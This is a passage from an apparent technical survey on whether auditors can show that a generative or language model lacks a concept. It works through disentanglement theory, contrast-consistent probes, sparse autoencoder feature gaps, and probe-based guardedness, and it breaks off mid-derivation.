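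To find out, the same researchers trained six methods, the β-VAE and five relatives, on simple images such as rendered shapes, toys, cars and a robot arm. They tried six settings for how strongly each method encourages disentanglement, and ran every combination with 50 random seeds, which fix the random choices in training, such as the starting weights. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account, covering over 14,000 models on eight datasets.

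On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A model with a bad setting often scored higher than one with a good setting because it had a better seed. An auditor who trains one β-VAE and finds no glasses latent may therefore have drawn an unlucky seed.

The researchers found no way to pick the best of many trained models without labels. None of the quantities they tried that training already produces, such as reconstruction error and the KL term, reliably tracked disentanglement. They also tried choosing settings on one labelled dataset and using them on another. When the same disentanglement score was used on both datasets, the chosen setting matched or beat a randomly selected model 59.6% of the time. When the score changed as well, the figure was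 52.7%, barely better than chance.

Even with labels, it was not always clear which model was better. Two models looked about equally disentangled when the researchers swept their latents. The first had a higher mutual information gap than the second (0.66 versus 0.33) but a lower DCI disentanglement score (0.77 versus 0.94).

The methods mostly made random draws from the encoder uncorrelated across latents. But researchers usually read the encoder's means, and for several methods these became more correlated as the push towards disentanglement grew. Even perfectly uncorrelated latents would not be enough to identify the named concept, as the example of the fully independent $w_1$ and $w_2$ shows.

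All the models had ten latents and the same network architecture, and the researchers fixed the six settings in advance, so an untried combination might do better. They also mention a later heuristic that looks for settings whose results are stable. Stability would show that training favours a particular set of latents, but not whether those latents match the concepts people have names for.

### Separating a concept and naming it

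Learning a concept from unlabelled data can fail in two ways, which call for different remedies. Separation fails when no single latent tracks the presence of glasses, as in the rotated generator. Naming fails when some latent does track it, but nothing in the data identifies that latent as the one for glasses.

Failing to separate the latents can make a concept look absent when it is present, and failing to name them correctly can lead a developer to lock the latent for hats and certify that the model draws no glasses. Identifiability theorems usually guarantee recovery of the latents "up to permutation", meaning in an unknown order. Mathematicians regard this as harmless, but it leaves an auditor not knowing which latent encodes which concept.

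Someone can easily identify which latent encodes glasses by varying each latent and looking at how the generated images change. That may not work for a private person's face or for illegal images.

### An observed auxiliary variable

One way to rule out the rotated latents is to record something else about each image, such as when it was taken. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018) call this an auxiliary variable in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*. They train a network to distinguish real pairs of data and auxiliary variable from pairs with a shuffled auxiliary variable, and prove that this can recover the original signals. Khemakhem and colleagues applied the idea to variational autoencoders. In their version, the distribution of the latents depends on the auxiliary variable $u$, and the latents must be independent of one another given $u$.

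To see why this helps, suppose that $u$ is the decade of the photograph, and that the glasses latent varies more in some decades than in others while the age latent does not. Within a decade, the rotated latents have covariance

$$\mathrm{Cov}(w_1, w_2 \mid u) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{Var}(z_2 \mid u) - \mathrm{Var}(z_1 \mid u)\big).$$

If $z_1$ has variance 2 and $z_2$ has variance 1 in the 1970s, the rotated latents have covariance −0.5. They are no longer independent, so they violate the model's assumption of independence.

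If only the averages shift between decades, however, the variances stay equal, the covariance stays at zero and the rotated model still fits the data. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that, in general, the data cannot separate Gaussian latents when only their means change.

Outside such exceptions, their theorem recovers each latent up to reordering and a possibly nonlinear rescaling. It requires that different latent values never produce the same noise-free image, and that the auxiliary variable take at least $nk + 1$ values with sufficiently different effects, where $n$ is the number of latents and $k$ is the number of adjustable parameters in each. Ten Gaussian latents whose means and variances both change would require 21 decades, so in practice one would use a finer variable, such as the year.

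On artificial data with five latents and 40 values of the auxiliary variable, the recovered latents had an average correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder and a β-VAE both failed to recover them. But the researchers made this data to fit the theorem. An auditor with real photographs cannot check whether glasses and age are independent within each year, and they probably aren't, because older people need glasses more often.

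The published paper also claimed that the theorem covered discrete data. Khemakhem and colleagues later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that something similar may hold. The theorem therefore does not currently cover text, which consists of discrete tokens.

Even where the guarantee holds, it does not establish which concept each latent represents. The year of a photograph helps separate the latent for glasses from the latent for age, but it does not indicate which is which.

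### Pairs of images

Pairs of images can solve one problem or both, depending on what the person collecting them knows. The matched pairs of Shu and colleagues show different people in the same glasses. The generator must learn to produce such pairs by keeping one latent fixed and redrawing the others.

The rotated generator cannot reproduce the real pairs. If it keeps $w_1$ and redraws $w_2$, one third of its pairs show glasses on only one face, which never happens in the real pairs. This is the intuition behind the consistency guarantee. The concept's name comes from the person who chose the pairs for their glasses.

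To guarantee that the latent changes only glasses, Shu and colleagues also need pairs that differ only in glasses, such as photographs of a person with and without them. They also prove that results for overlapping sets of attributes can be combined. For example, a developer might have some pairs that match in glasses and lighting, and others that match in glasses and pose. If one group of latents is consistent for glasses and lighting, and another for glasses and pose, the latent common to both groups is consistent for glasses alone.

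They tested a version of this rule for pairs that differ in known factors, and the results agreed with the theory in five of six cases. In the sixth, the generator had failed to reproduce the distribution of the training pairs, and the theorem includes no way for a developer to detect that failure.

Chen and Batmanghelich (2019), in *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement by Pairwise Similarities*, require less supervision. A person judges whether two images are similar in one chosen respect, answering with a yes or no or a number. These judgements substantially improved disentanglement in their experiments. The judgements also supply a name for the concept, since the person knows which respect they were judging.

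*Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) uses pairs of images that differ in a few factors, but doesn't need a person to identify which ones, so two nearby frames of a video can serve as a pair. The method treats a latent as shared if its difference between the two images is below the midpoint between the smallest and largest differences for that pair. It then averages each shared latent across the two images.

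Image pairs that differ in only some factors provably identify the latents up to reordering and rescaling, given unlimited data, independent and continuous factors, a smooth and reversible process for making images, and a known number of changed factors. The proof also requires a condition that matters a great deal for auditing, which is that for every factor, there are sometimes two pairs for which it is the only factor both keep fixed.

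Pairs of video frames would often break this condition. People rarely put on glasses between one frame and the next. If no pair differs in glasses, every pair shares that factor, so no pair can share only some other factor. If hats and glasses always change together, no pair can share only one of them, and the pairs cannot be used to separate the two. A yes-or-no property also fits the assumption of continuous factors only as a cut-off on something continuous, as in the rotation example.

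In experiments with over 15,000 models on five datasets, including photographs of a robot arm, the method reliably learned disentangled latents, and the researchers could choose good models without labels. For an auditor who has video, this is the best practical way to separate the concepts. It still does not show which latent encodes the named concept, because the training data does not identify what changed.

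### A small number of labels

Labels are the most direct remedy. Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, trained over 52,000 models on four datasets of simple images, with either 100 or 1,000 labelled examples. They first used the labels only to choose among models trained without them. Even with 100 labelled examples, models that scored well on the mutual information gap or the DCI score usually also did well on a separate test with 10,000 examples. Using the labels during training worked better still.

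The labels did not have to be very good. Selection still worked when the researchers sorted each factor's values into at most five categories, or gave every label a 10% chance of being random. It worked somewhat less well when they labelled only two randomly chosen factors.

This result comes from experiments on shapes, toys and cars, and it carries no guarantee for any particular model. The number 100 is also misleading for rare concepts. If glasses appear in one image in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that 100 randomly chosen images contain none, and a 37% chance that 1,000 contain none. The auditor therefore has to search for positive examples deliberately. Searching for illegal imagery may itself be a crime, and outlier detectors trained on unrelated images are one attempt to avoid having to do so.

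An auditor who has labels may not need disentangled latents. To learn whether the latents encode glasses at all, it is simpler to train a probe on all of them together, and the rotation makes no difference to a linear probe. Disentangled latents are more useful to a developer who wants to lock a concept without changing anything else.

Labels can also be reserved for naming the latents. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts with latents that a method based on causal assumptions has already separated, then uses a few labels to work out which latent corresponds to which human concept and how to convert one into the other. It gives error guarantees with a limited number of labels when the conversion is linear, but for more flexible conversions the guarantees hold only as the number of labels grows without limit. On one set of benchmarks, the estimator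 was slightly less accurate than a neural network that took a hundred times as much computing time.

This comes closest to what an auditor needs, which is a statement that a particular latent represents glasses, with a bound on the error. But the guarantee covers only the matching, and if the first stage has left glasses mixed with age, no latent is a correct match.

*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) uses comparisons between classes of examples as supervision, without assuming a particular mathematical form for how concepts produce images. If the classes differ enough in some concepts, the method can identify those even when it cannot identify the rest. Concepts that similar classes share remain unidentifiable. In a collection sorted by profession, for example, glasses might be equally common among librarians and accountants, so comparing those two classes would not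 isolate glasses as a concept. The method could therefore identify many of a model's concepts but not the one being audited.

Labels on something other than the concept itself are riskier. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) reviews systems in which a network recognises concepts and a fixed rule combines them into an answer, with training labels only for the answer. If the rule is "the person is wearing glasses or a hat", a network that calls every hat "glasses" and every pair of glasses "hat" gets every answer right, and more data of the same kind will never expose the swap. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. In this example, the network has separated the two concepts perfectly and only the names are wrong.

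No general theory yet covers both failures. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) gives two theorems for deciding when a method without labels can identify concepts, a question that also arises for sparse autoencoders. It leaves two cases for future work: weak supervision, such as pairs or class labels, and data that no model under consideration fits exactly. Both cases nearly always apply when auditing a real generator.

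### The same problem in language models

The best-known attempt to find a named concept without labels looked for truth in language models. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) aimed to read from a model's activations whether a statement is true, even when the model's output is wrong. Its method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the activations for each statement and subtracts the average for all statements ending in the same word, so that the method does not simply detect whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No".

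A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training uses no answers and minimises the average of

$$\big(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The squared difference pushes the two probabilities to add up to one. The other term pushes the smaller one towards zero, which stops the probe from outputting 50% for everything. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few features other than truth would be this consistent.

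Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Putting wrong answers in the prompt to mislead a model called UnifiedQA lowered the accuracy of its own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%.

The loss has the same value if "true" and "false" are swapped. Burns and colleagues reported whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, which requires the correct answers, though they also describe a way that could in principle choose between the two without those answers. This ambiguity is small, and a single labelled question would usually resolve it.

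*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) shows that a CCS probe can reach the lowest possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. The probe gives the "Yes" statement probability 1 and the "No" statement probability 0 if the number is even, and does the reverse if it is odd. The probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so the loss is zero, and a probe that tracks truth can do no better. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, with a slightly corrected version of the loss, any CCS probe can be converted into one for an arbitrary property with the same loss.

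These proofs show only that such probes exist. Training may not find them, and a linear probe may be unable to express some of them. The probe that training finds depends on which features are most prominent in the activations. To test this, the researchers asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. The unlabelled methods had predicted sentiment well with ordinary prompts, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes instead predicted the added word perfectly, and whether they did so depended only on their random starting point.

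Stray words like these are unlikely in real data, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested a more natural addition. They added a sentence stating the opinion, again chosen at random, of a character called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. In another experiment, they described Alice's general attitude without giving her answer. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes learned to predict her answer.

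*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a different normalisation to deal with such distractions. This can make CCS more useful by changing which feature is most prominent, but the loss still does not favour truth over any other yes-or-no property. A larger or newer language model would not change that, because the proof does not depend on the model.

When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the model's activations for the film reviews, the reviews formed two clear groups, one for "Banana" and one for "Shed". Within each group, the positive and negative reviews were still visibly separate, so the model had encoded sentiment. An auditor who searched for sentiment without labels, and found a probe that predicted it no better than chance, would have been wrong to certify that it was absent.

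## What a missing feature in a sparse autoencoder shows

Large language models and diffusion models have no short list of latent variables to sweep, and their individual neurons are also hard to interpret. Since 2023, researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders to search these models for concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, and many features match concepts that people have words for.

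### How the dictionary is built and named

The method rests on two hypotheses, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) sets out before applying it to one of Anthropic's commercial models. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network represents each concept as a direction. The more strongly glasses are present, for example, the further the activations move along the "glasses" direction. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network uses more of these directions than it has activations. A layer with 768 activations can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more if they may overlap slightly. The overlap means that each active concept slightly disturbs the readings for the others, which is tolerable as long as only a few concepts are active at once.

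If both hypotheses hold, one can try to work backwards from the activations to the concepts. For activations $x$, the encoder computes a strength $f_i$ for each feature, and the decoder adds up the features' directions $d_i$ in proportion to their strengths:

$$f_i(x) = \max(0,\; w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

Training minimises the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|.$$

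The squared error falls as the reconstruction gets closer to the input. Each active feature adds to the penalty, so the autoencoder uses only a few at a time. A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest features for each input.

Training doesn't label the features. To label one, researchers collect the texts that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. When there are millions of features, they use a language model to do this and write a short description of each. They can then test a description by increasing the feature's activation and checking whether the output of the model being studied changes to match. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, its chatbot mentioned the bridge in nearly every answer.

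### From "no feature" to "no concept"

A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of named features may not include everything the model represents, so an auditor who searches it for "glasses" and finds nothing cannot conclude that the model has no such concept.

A claim that a concept is absent requires that whenever the concept is present, some feature with the right name is active. Templeton and colleagues tried to show the converse, that when a feature is active, its concept is reliably present in the text. A sparse autoencoder can do very well on their test and still do badly on the one an absence claim needs. The auditor also has to assume that the search would have found the feature if it existed, and that the concept would show up in the layer being searched.

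### The missing London boroughs

In a study published in May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The model is old now, but the study is still useful because the researchers could test what the model knew without relying on the dictionaries. When asked, the model listed all the London boroughs and could name dozens of streets in many of them.

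Templeton and colleagues then looked for London's 32 boroughs in the largest dictionary. For each borough, they gave the model a prompt containing the name and took the five features that were most active on the last token. Claude described what activated each feature, and a person judged whether the description was specific to that borough. They found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, so an auditor relying on this search would have declared about 13 of them missing from a model that could list all 32.

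Some of those boroughs may have had a feature that ranked sixth or got a poor description. But the researchers also found a more systematic cause. They checked 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and compared how often each name appeared in text with whether it had a feature. Common elements almost always had one, and rare elements did not. A concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. A feature counted as live if it became active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens.

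The largest dictionary had only about 12 million live features, since 65% of its features were dead. Its threshold frequency was therefore slightly below one mention in 12 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a dictionary would need around a billion live features to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. A private person's name or a minor illustrator's style could easily be that rare.

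The test for dead features can wrongly flag working features for rare concepts. A sample of ten million tokens has only about a 10% chance of containing a concept that appears once in a hundred million, so a working feature for that concept would usually look dead. An auditor who discards dead features before searching could discard the feature for the sensitive concept.

It is also unclear whether a feature's appearance depends on how often the concept occurs in the autoencoder's training data or in the model's. The study could not separate the two because the autoencoder's training text closely resembled the model's. If the autoencoder's data matters, auditors who train it on ordinary data, in which the concept hardly occurs, can end up with no feature for a concept the model does encode. For illegal imagery, they may have no lawful alternative to such data.

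A model can still encode a concept when the autoencoder has no feature dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" are together enough to specify New York City. The concept may also lie in the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, which was up to 35% of the variance in their work.

Even a sparse autoencoder with better reconstruction could miss a rare concept. Suppose a concept appears in one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance in the activations on those tokens. It then accounts for only one part in ten million of the total variance, so a dictionary could explain 99.9999% of the variance while leaving it out. A β-VAE leaves small details such as an earring out of its reconstructions for much the same reason.

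### Features that split or develop gaps

A bigger dictionary adds features for rare concepts, but it can also split the feature for a common concept into several more specific ones, which is called feature splitting. The smallest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a "punctuation" feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. An auditor who searches for the general feature would then find nothing, although a search for the specific ones would succeed.

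Feature absorption is harder to notice, because the general feature remains but does not activate in some cases where it should. Suppose a model represents sunglasses as the sum of a "glasses" direction and a "dark lenses" direction, which are perpendicular and of length one. An autoencoder with a feature for each incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$ on every picture of sunglasses. If it instead represents these pictures with a single "sunglasses" feature along the sum of the two directions, it reconstructs the activations equally well and the penalty is only $\sqrt{2}\lambda \approx 1.41\lambda$. Training therefore favours the merged feature, and the "glasses" feature does not activate when the glasses are dark. A developer who monitors that feature would record no glasses on a face in sunglasses.

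One standard benchmark measures absorption as the share of a concept's cases that its main feature misses and other features pick up. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the score with a feature for words starting with S. If that feature misses 3 in 10 of these words and more specific features pick them up, the score is 30%.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, tracked a feature for the initial letter "a" in an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers. In a dictionary of 512 features, this feature responded to 96% of the words starting with "ab". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature responded to only 24% of them, and a new "ab" feature responded to 87%.

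They also found that, for some letters, the general feature got worse as the dictionary grew and then recovered at still larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest ones did, so too strict a limit on active features may have caused it. An auditor can therefore find the same concept present, missing and present again in three increasingly large dictionaries of the same model.

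Training on more data does not reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained four kinds of autoencoder on 5 million to 500 million tokens and found no consistent fall in absorption as the data increased.

### Different runs, different dictionaries

Two autoencoders can also learn different features when they differ only in their random starting weights. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that the overlap between two runs of the standard design has been as low as 30%. They argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement, and show that it can be much higher. With TopK autoencoders, matched directions from two runs had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical.

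However, two autoencoders can learn similar dictionaries and still activate different features on the same input. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The matched directions had an average similarity of 0.81, but of the features that either autoencoder activated on a given input, only about 40% were active in both. Letting features take negative values raised this to 63%. The same change made almost no difference on a vision model.

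An autoencoder that reconstructs activations well may still lack features that it would learn from more data. Using the language model Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, one design reconstructed the activations almost as well as the reference, but only 2% of its features closely matched a reference feature. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

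The autoencoders can disagree in this way even if neither has lost information. Ghosh and colleagues cite Gerasimov and others, who found that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that do recur across runs. Two runs may therefore produce different axes within the same plane, as with the rotated face generator.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg are more optimistic. In dictionaries of 4,096 features for two large embedding models, about 70% of the features had a close match in every larger dictionary they trained. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the figure was at most 15%. But common features were the most likely to persist, and the concepts people want to certify as absent are usually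 rare.

### Concepts that need several features

Some concepts have no single direction in a model's activations. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined the activations of Llama 3.1 8B for concepts that vary continuously. The days of the week form a loop, and years, temperatures, colours and people's ages lie along curves or curved surfaces. The model uses these shapes to make predictions. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", its predictions shifted smoothly from one day to the other.

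Five kinds of sparse autoencoder all broke these curves into pieces. To represent calendar years, most of them learned some features that depended on the last digit, and so were active once every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. No single feature represented the year. A company that had to show its model does not encode age, a protected attribute, could search for an "age" feature and find none, even though dozens of features together encoded each person's age.

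Researchers can sometimes recover a concept that is split across several features. Bhalla and colleagues grouped features by whether they tend to be active together or to exclude each other, and recovered temperature, colour and political bias without labels. They call this a workaround, because many features respond to more than one thing, which makes the groups less distinct.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, work out exactly when features can pick out a concept. In the standard design, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Let $C$ be the set of activations where the concept is present and $D$ the set where it is absent. A single feature can separate them only if

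$$\mathrm{Conv}(C) \cap \overline{\mathrm{Conv}(D)} = \varnothing,$$

where $\mathrm{Conv}$ fills in everything between the points of a set and the bar adds its edge.

Suppose a model arranges people by age along a straight line. No single feature can pick out the middle-aged, because there are younger people on one side of them and older people on the other. Two features can do it together if one is active above 40, the other is active below 60, and the auditor counts only people who activate both. But no such combination can pick out people who are under 20 or over 60, however large the dictionary is, because features that are all active at both ends of the line are also all active everywhere in between.

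Representing a human concept often takes a combination of features. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, compared features with HowNet, a database in which experts have broken word meanings into basic units. A few features matched a unit on their own. More often, several features from different layers had to be combined to represent a unit, so searching a single layer for a single feature would usually have failed.

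### When theory guarantees recovery

All these failures come from particular autoencoders, and a better one might avoid them. Identifiability theorems concern whether the activations determine the right dictionary at all.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a network that learns to predict labels from inputs. A reversible process creates each input from latents $z$, and the label depends on weighted sums of those latents. The number of independent sums is the number of effective latents, $n'$. If the layer has $m$ neurons and $m \ge n'$, then the best possible training result has activations of the form

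$$h(z) = Az + \nu(z),$$

where $\nu(z)$ is a remainder that has no effect on the predictions. The part that matters is a linear mixture of the latents. As with the rotated generator, no neuron has to correspond to glasses, but nothing has bent the information out of shape. With fewer neurons than effective latents, recovery generically fails, meaning that it fails outside special cases. The best activations are then a nonlinear distortion of the latents, and no linear method can undo it.

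Zhou and Klindt need two more conditions to recover individual latents from the mixture. At most $k$ latents may be active at once, and the true mixing matrix must satisfy the spark condition, which requires its smallest linearly dependent set of columns to have more than $2k$ members. The size of that set is called the matrix's spark.

For example, suppose a layer with two neurons represents glasses as $(1,0)$, a hat as $(0,1)$ and a moustache as $(1,1)$. Any two of these columns are linearly independent, but all three are not, so the spark is 3. If each face has at most one of the three features, then $k = 1$, the condition $3 > 2$ holds, and the activations determine which one it has, if any. If a face can have two, the condition becomes $3 > 4$ and fails. The activations $(1,1)$ could then mean either a moustache or glasses and a hat. An autoencoder with a perfect dictionary might report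 a moustache in both cases, so the auditor would miss the glasses.

When the spark condition holds, there is only one way to explain the activations with $k$ latents, but an autoencoder still has to find it. Zhou and Klindt tested recovery on artificial data that met their conditions. Recovery was almost perfect when the true latents were available for training. Dictionary learning without labels reached a correlation of about 0.86 when only one latent was active at a time, and did notably worse when more were active.

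An auditor could not check these conditions on a real model. Nobody knows how many effective latents underlie photographs or text, or what the true mixing matrix is, and training never reaches the exact optimum that the theorem assumes. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap to be whether true sparse latents exist, which they say may be a philosophical question. Their setting loosely fits a language model, if the next token is treated as the label, but it does not fit a diffusion model, which has no labels to predict.

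The older theorem that Song and colleagues rely on shows that two dictionaries satisfying the spark condition must agree if both exactly reproduce a suitable set of $k\binom{d}{k}^2$ examples, where $d$ is the number of features and $k$ is the number active at a time. Nelson and colleagues used 4,096 features with 40 active at a time, for which the formula gives more than $10^{194}$ examples.

Nelson and colleagues therefore look for a condition that someone can measure. A classical requirement, the restricted isometry property, is that

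$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sparse list of strengths $z$, where $D$ is now the dictionary. In other words, decoding must roughly preserve lengths, which rules out confusions like the moustache. Checking every set of 40 features out of 4,096 would mean about $10^{96}$ checks. Nelson and colleagues require the property only for sets of features that actually occur together in pairs of inputs, and estimate how well it holds from samples. If it holds, the data are varied enough and the reconstruction error is small, they prove that two training runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same strengths.

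On artificial data, the most elaborate autoencoder tested came close to this ideal, with two runs agreeing on 99.7% of active features. On Pythia-160M, the same design agreed on only 37.5%. The condition is limited to the data the auditor has sampled, so it does not cover a concept that never occurs there. The theorem is also about agreement between runs, and two autoencoders can agree perfectly when neither has a feature for the concept.

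The theorem of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg is closer to what an auditor wants, because it identifies which concepts a dictionary will contain. It assumes that a true set of sparse features exists and that any two of them sometimes occur separately. A well-trained dictionary of size $m$ then recovers feature $i$ whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where the $p$'s are the features' frequencies in descending order and $C$ is a constant. A concept has to be common compared with everything that did not fit into the dictionary, taken together. If frequencies fall as $1/i^2$ and $C$ is 1, a dictionary of a million features is guaranteed to contain only about the thousand most common ones. In simulations, dictionaries recovered many more than the theorem promises. Still, an auditor cannot measure the total frequency of concepts that are missing from the dictionary, and for a rare concept the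 guarantee probably fails anyway.

Hu and colleagues come closest to a check on real image generators. They prove that the features and their combinations stay distinguishable if no two features overlap by more than $1/(2K-1)$, where $K$ is the largest number active at once and overlap is measured in a way that reflects the model's own activations. With 50 active features, the limit is about 0.01. They then measured the highest percentile of overlap and activity at which the condition held. For their own autoencoder, this averaged 98.5 in both Stable Diffusion v1.5 and FLUX.2, a much newer image generator. The sensitive concept could be in the remaining percentile or two, or in the roughly 14% of the variance in Stable Diffusion that the features did not explain. Even a perfect score would not show that the dictionary is complete, because the condition only tests whether its features are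 distinct from one another.

### Known and unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. They cite two large evaluations. Kantamneni and others tested predictors on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Predictors trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations, even when labels were scarce or noisy. Wu and others tested detection of 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods outperformed the autoencoder. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

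Part of the explanation is that an autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so the features cannot contain more information than the activations do. Errors also matter less in discovery. If a feature suggests that headlines about protests attract readers, a researcher can label the headlines and check, so it hardly matters that the feature missed some protests. In detection, every miss is a wrong answer. Certifying absence is an extreme case of acting on a known concept, because the auditor names the concept in advance and a single miss can make the certificate false.

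Researchers have good replies to this position. Peng, Movva and colleagues themselves cite more recent successes with known concepts, including steering with better-chosen features and removing concepts from diffusion models. Bhalla and colleagues attribute many of the bad results to reading features one at a time when a group of features represents the concept. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg expect larger dictionaries with suitable sparsity to recover more features, both general and specific. Each of these approaches could make a search more sensitive, but none bounds the chance of missing a concept that the model encodes, and a certificate of absence would need such a bound.

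Finding a feature is much stronger evidence than failing to find one. If amplifying a feature makes the model draw glasses, the claim that it cannot draw them is false. Researchers have used features this way to reactivate concepts that models were supposed to have lost. Features can also show an auditor what to test. If a lender removed sex from its model's inputs, an auditor using a sparse autoencoder might find that the model's decisions depend on a feature for maternity leave, which nobody had thought to test.

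An auditor who can name the concept and has labelled examples of it should usually start with a probe on the raw activations, because these include the part that the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

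## Proving that a representation carries no information about a concept

A probe can mislead an auditor about whether a model encodes a concept such as glasses. A flexible probe can learn to detect glasses by itself, even when the activations barely encode them. A probe can also miss glasses that another kind of probe would find. A proof that covers a whole family of probes at once would rule out such misses within that family.

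### What a probe's success and failure show

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech, using the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then trained the same probes on a control task, in which each word had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on this task only by recognising words and memorising their labels.

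A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two scores selectivity, and it was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the larger one. The larger probe could have reached most of its accuracy by memorising, which makes its score weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units raised the selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task.

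*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this control task doesn't resemble language. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but it always has the same label in the control task. Selectivity is still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes it as the baseline for judging a probe. Researchers now design controls to test for the specific shortcut they are worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether its probes only detected how far along a chain of reasoning an activation came from. One control shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 main probes beat it.

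Control tasks guard against finding a concept that isn't there. When a probe fails to find a concept, such as glasses, the auditor needs a different check, because the probe may have had too few labels or been trained poorly. The auditor can train the same kind of probe, with the same number of examples, on something the activations are known to encode, such as hats. If that probe also fails to detect hats, the failure on glasses is not evidence that the activations lack information about glasses. If it detects hats, the auditor has learned only that this kind of probe does not detect glasses in these activations, and another kind might.

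### Guardedness and the linear case

From here on, $X$ is a representation, such as the activations of one layer, $C$ is the concept, and $Z$ is what remains of $X$ after erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, define guardedness relative to a family of predictors and a family of loss functions, which score how bad a prediction is. In the cases that matter here, $X$ guards $C$ if every predictor $\eta$ and every loss $L$ in those families satisfy

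$$\mathbb{E}[L(\eta(X), C)] \;\ge\; \inf_b\, \mathbb{E}[L(b, C)].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the best constant answer, and no predictor in the family can improve on it. If 30% of faces have glasses, for example, a constant answer might be "30% likely" for every face.

The strongest form of guardedness covers all predictors, and it holds when the mutual information is zero:

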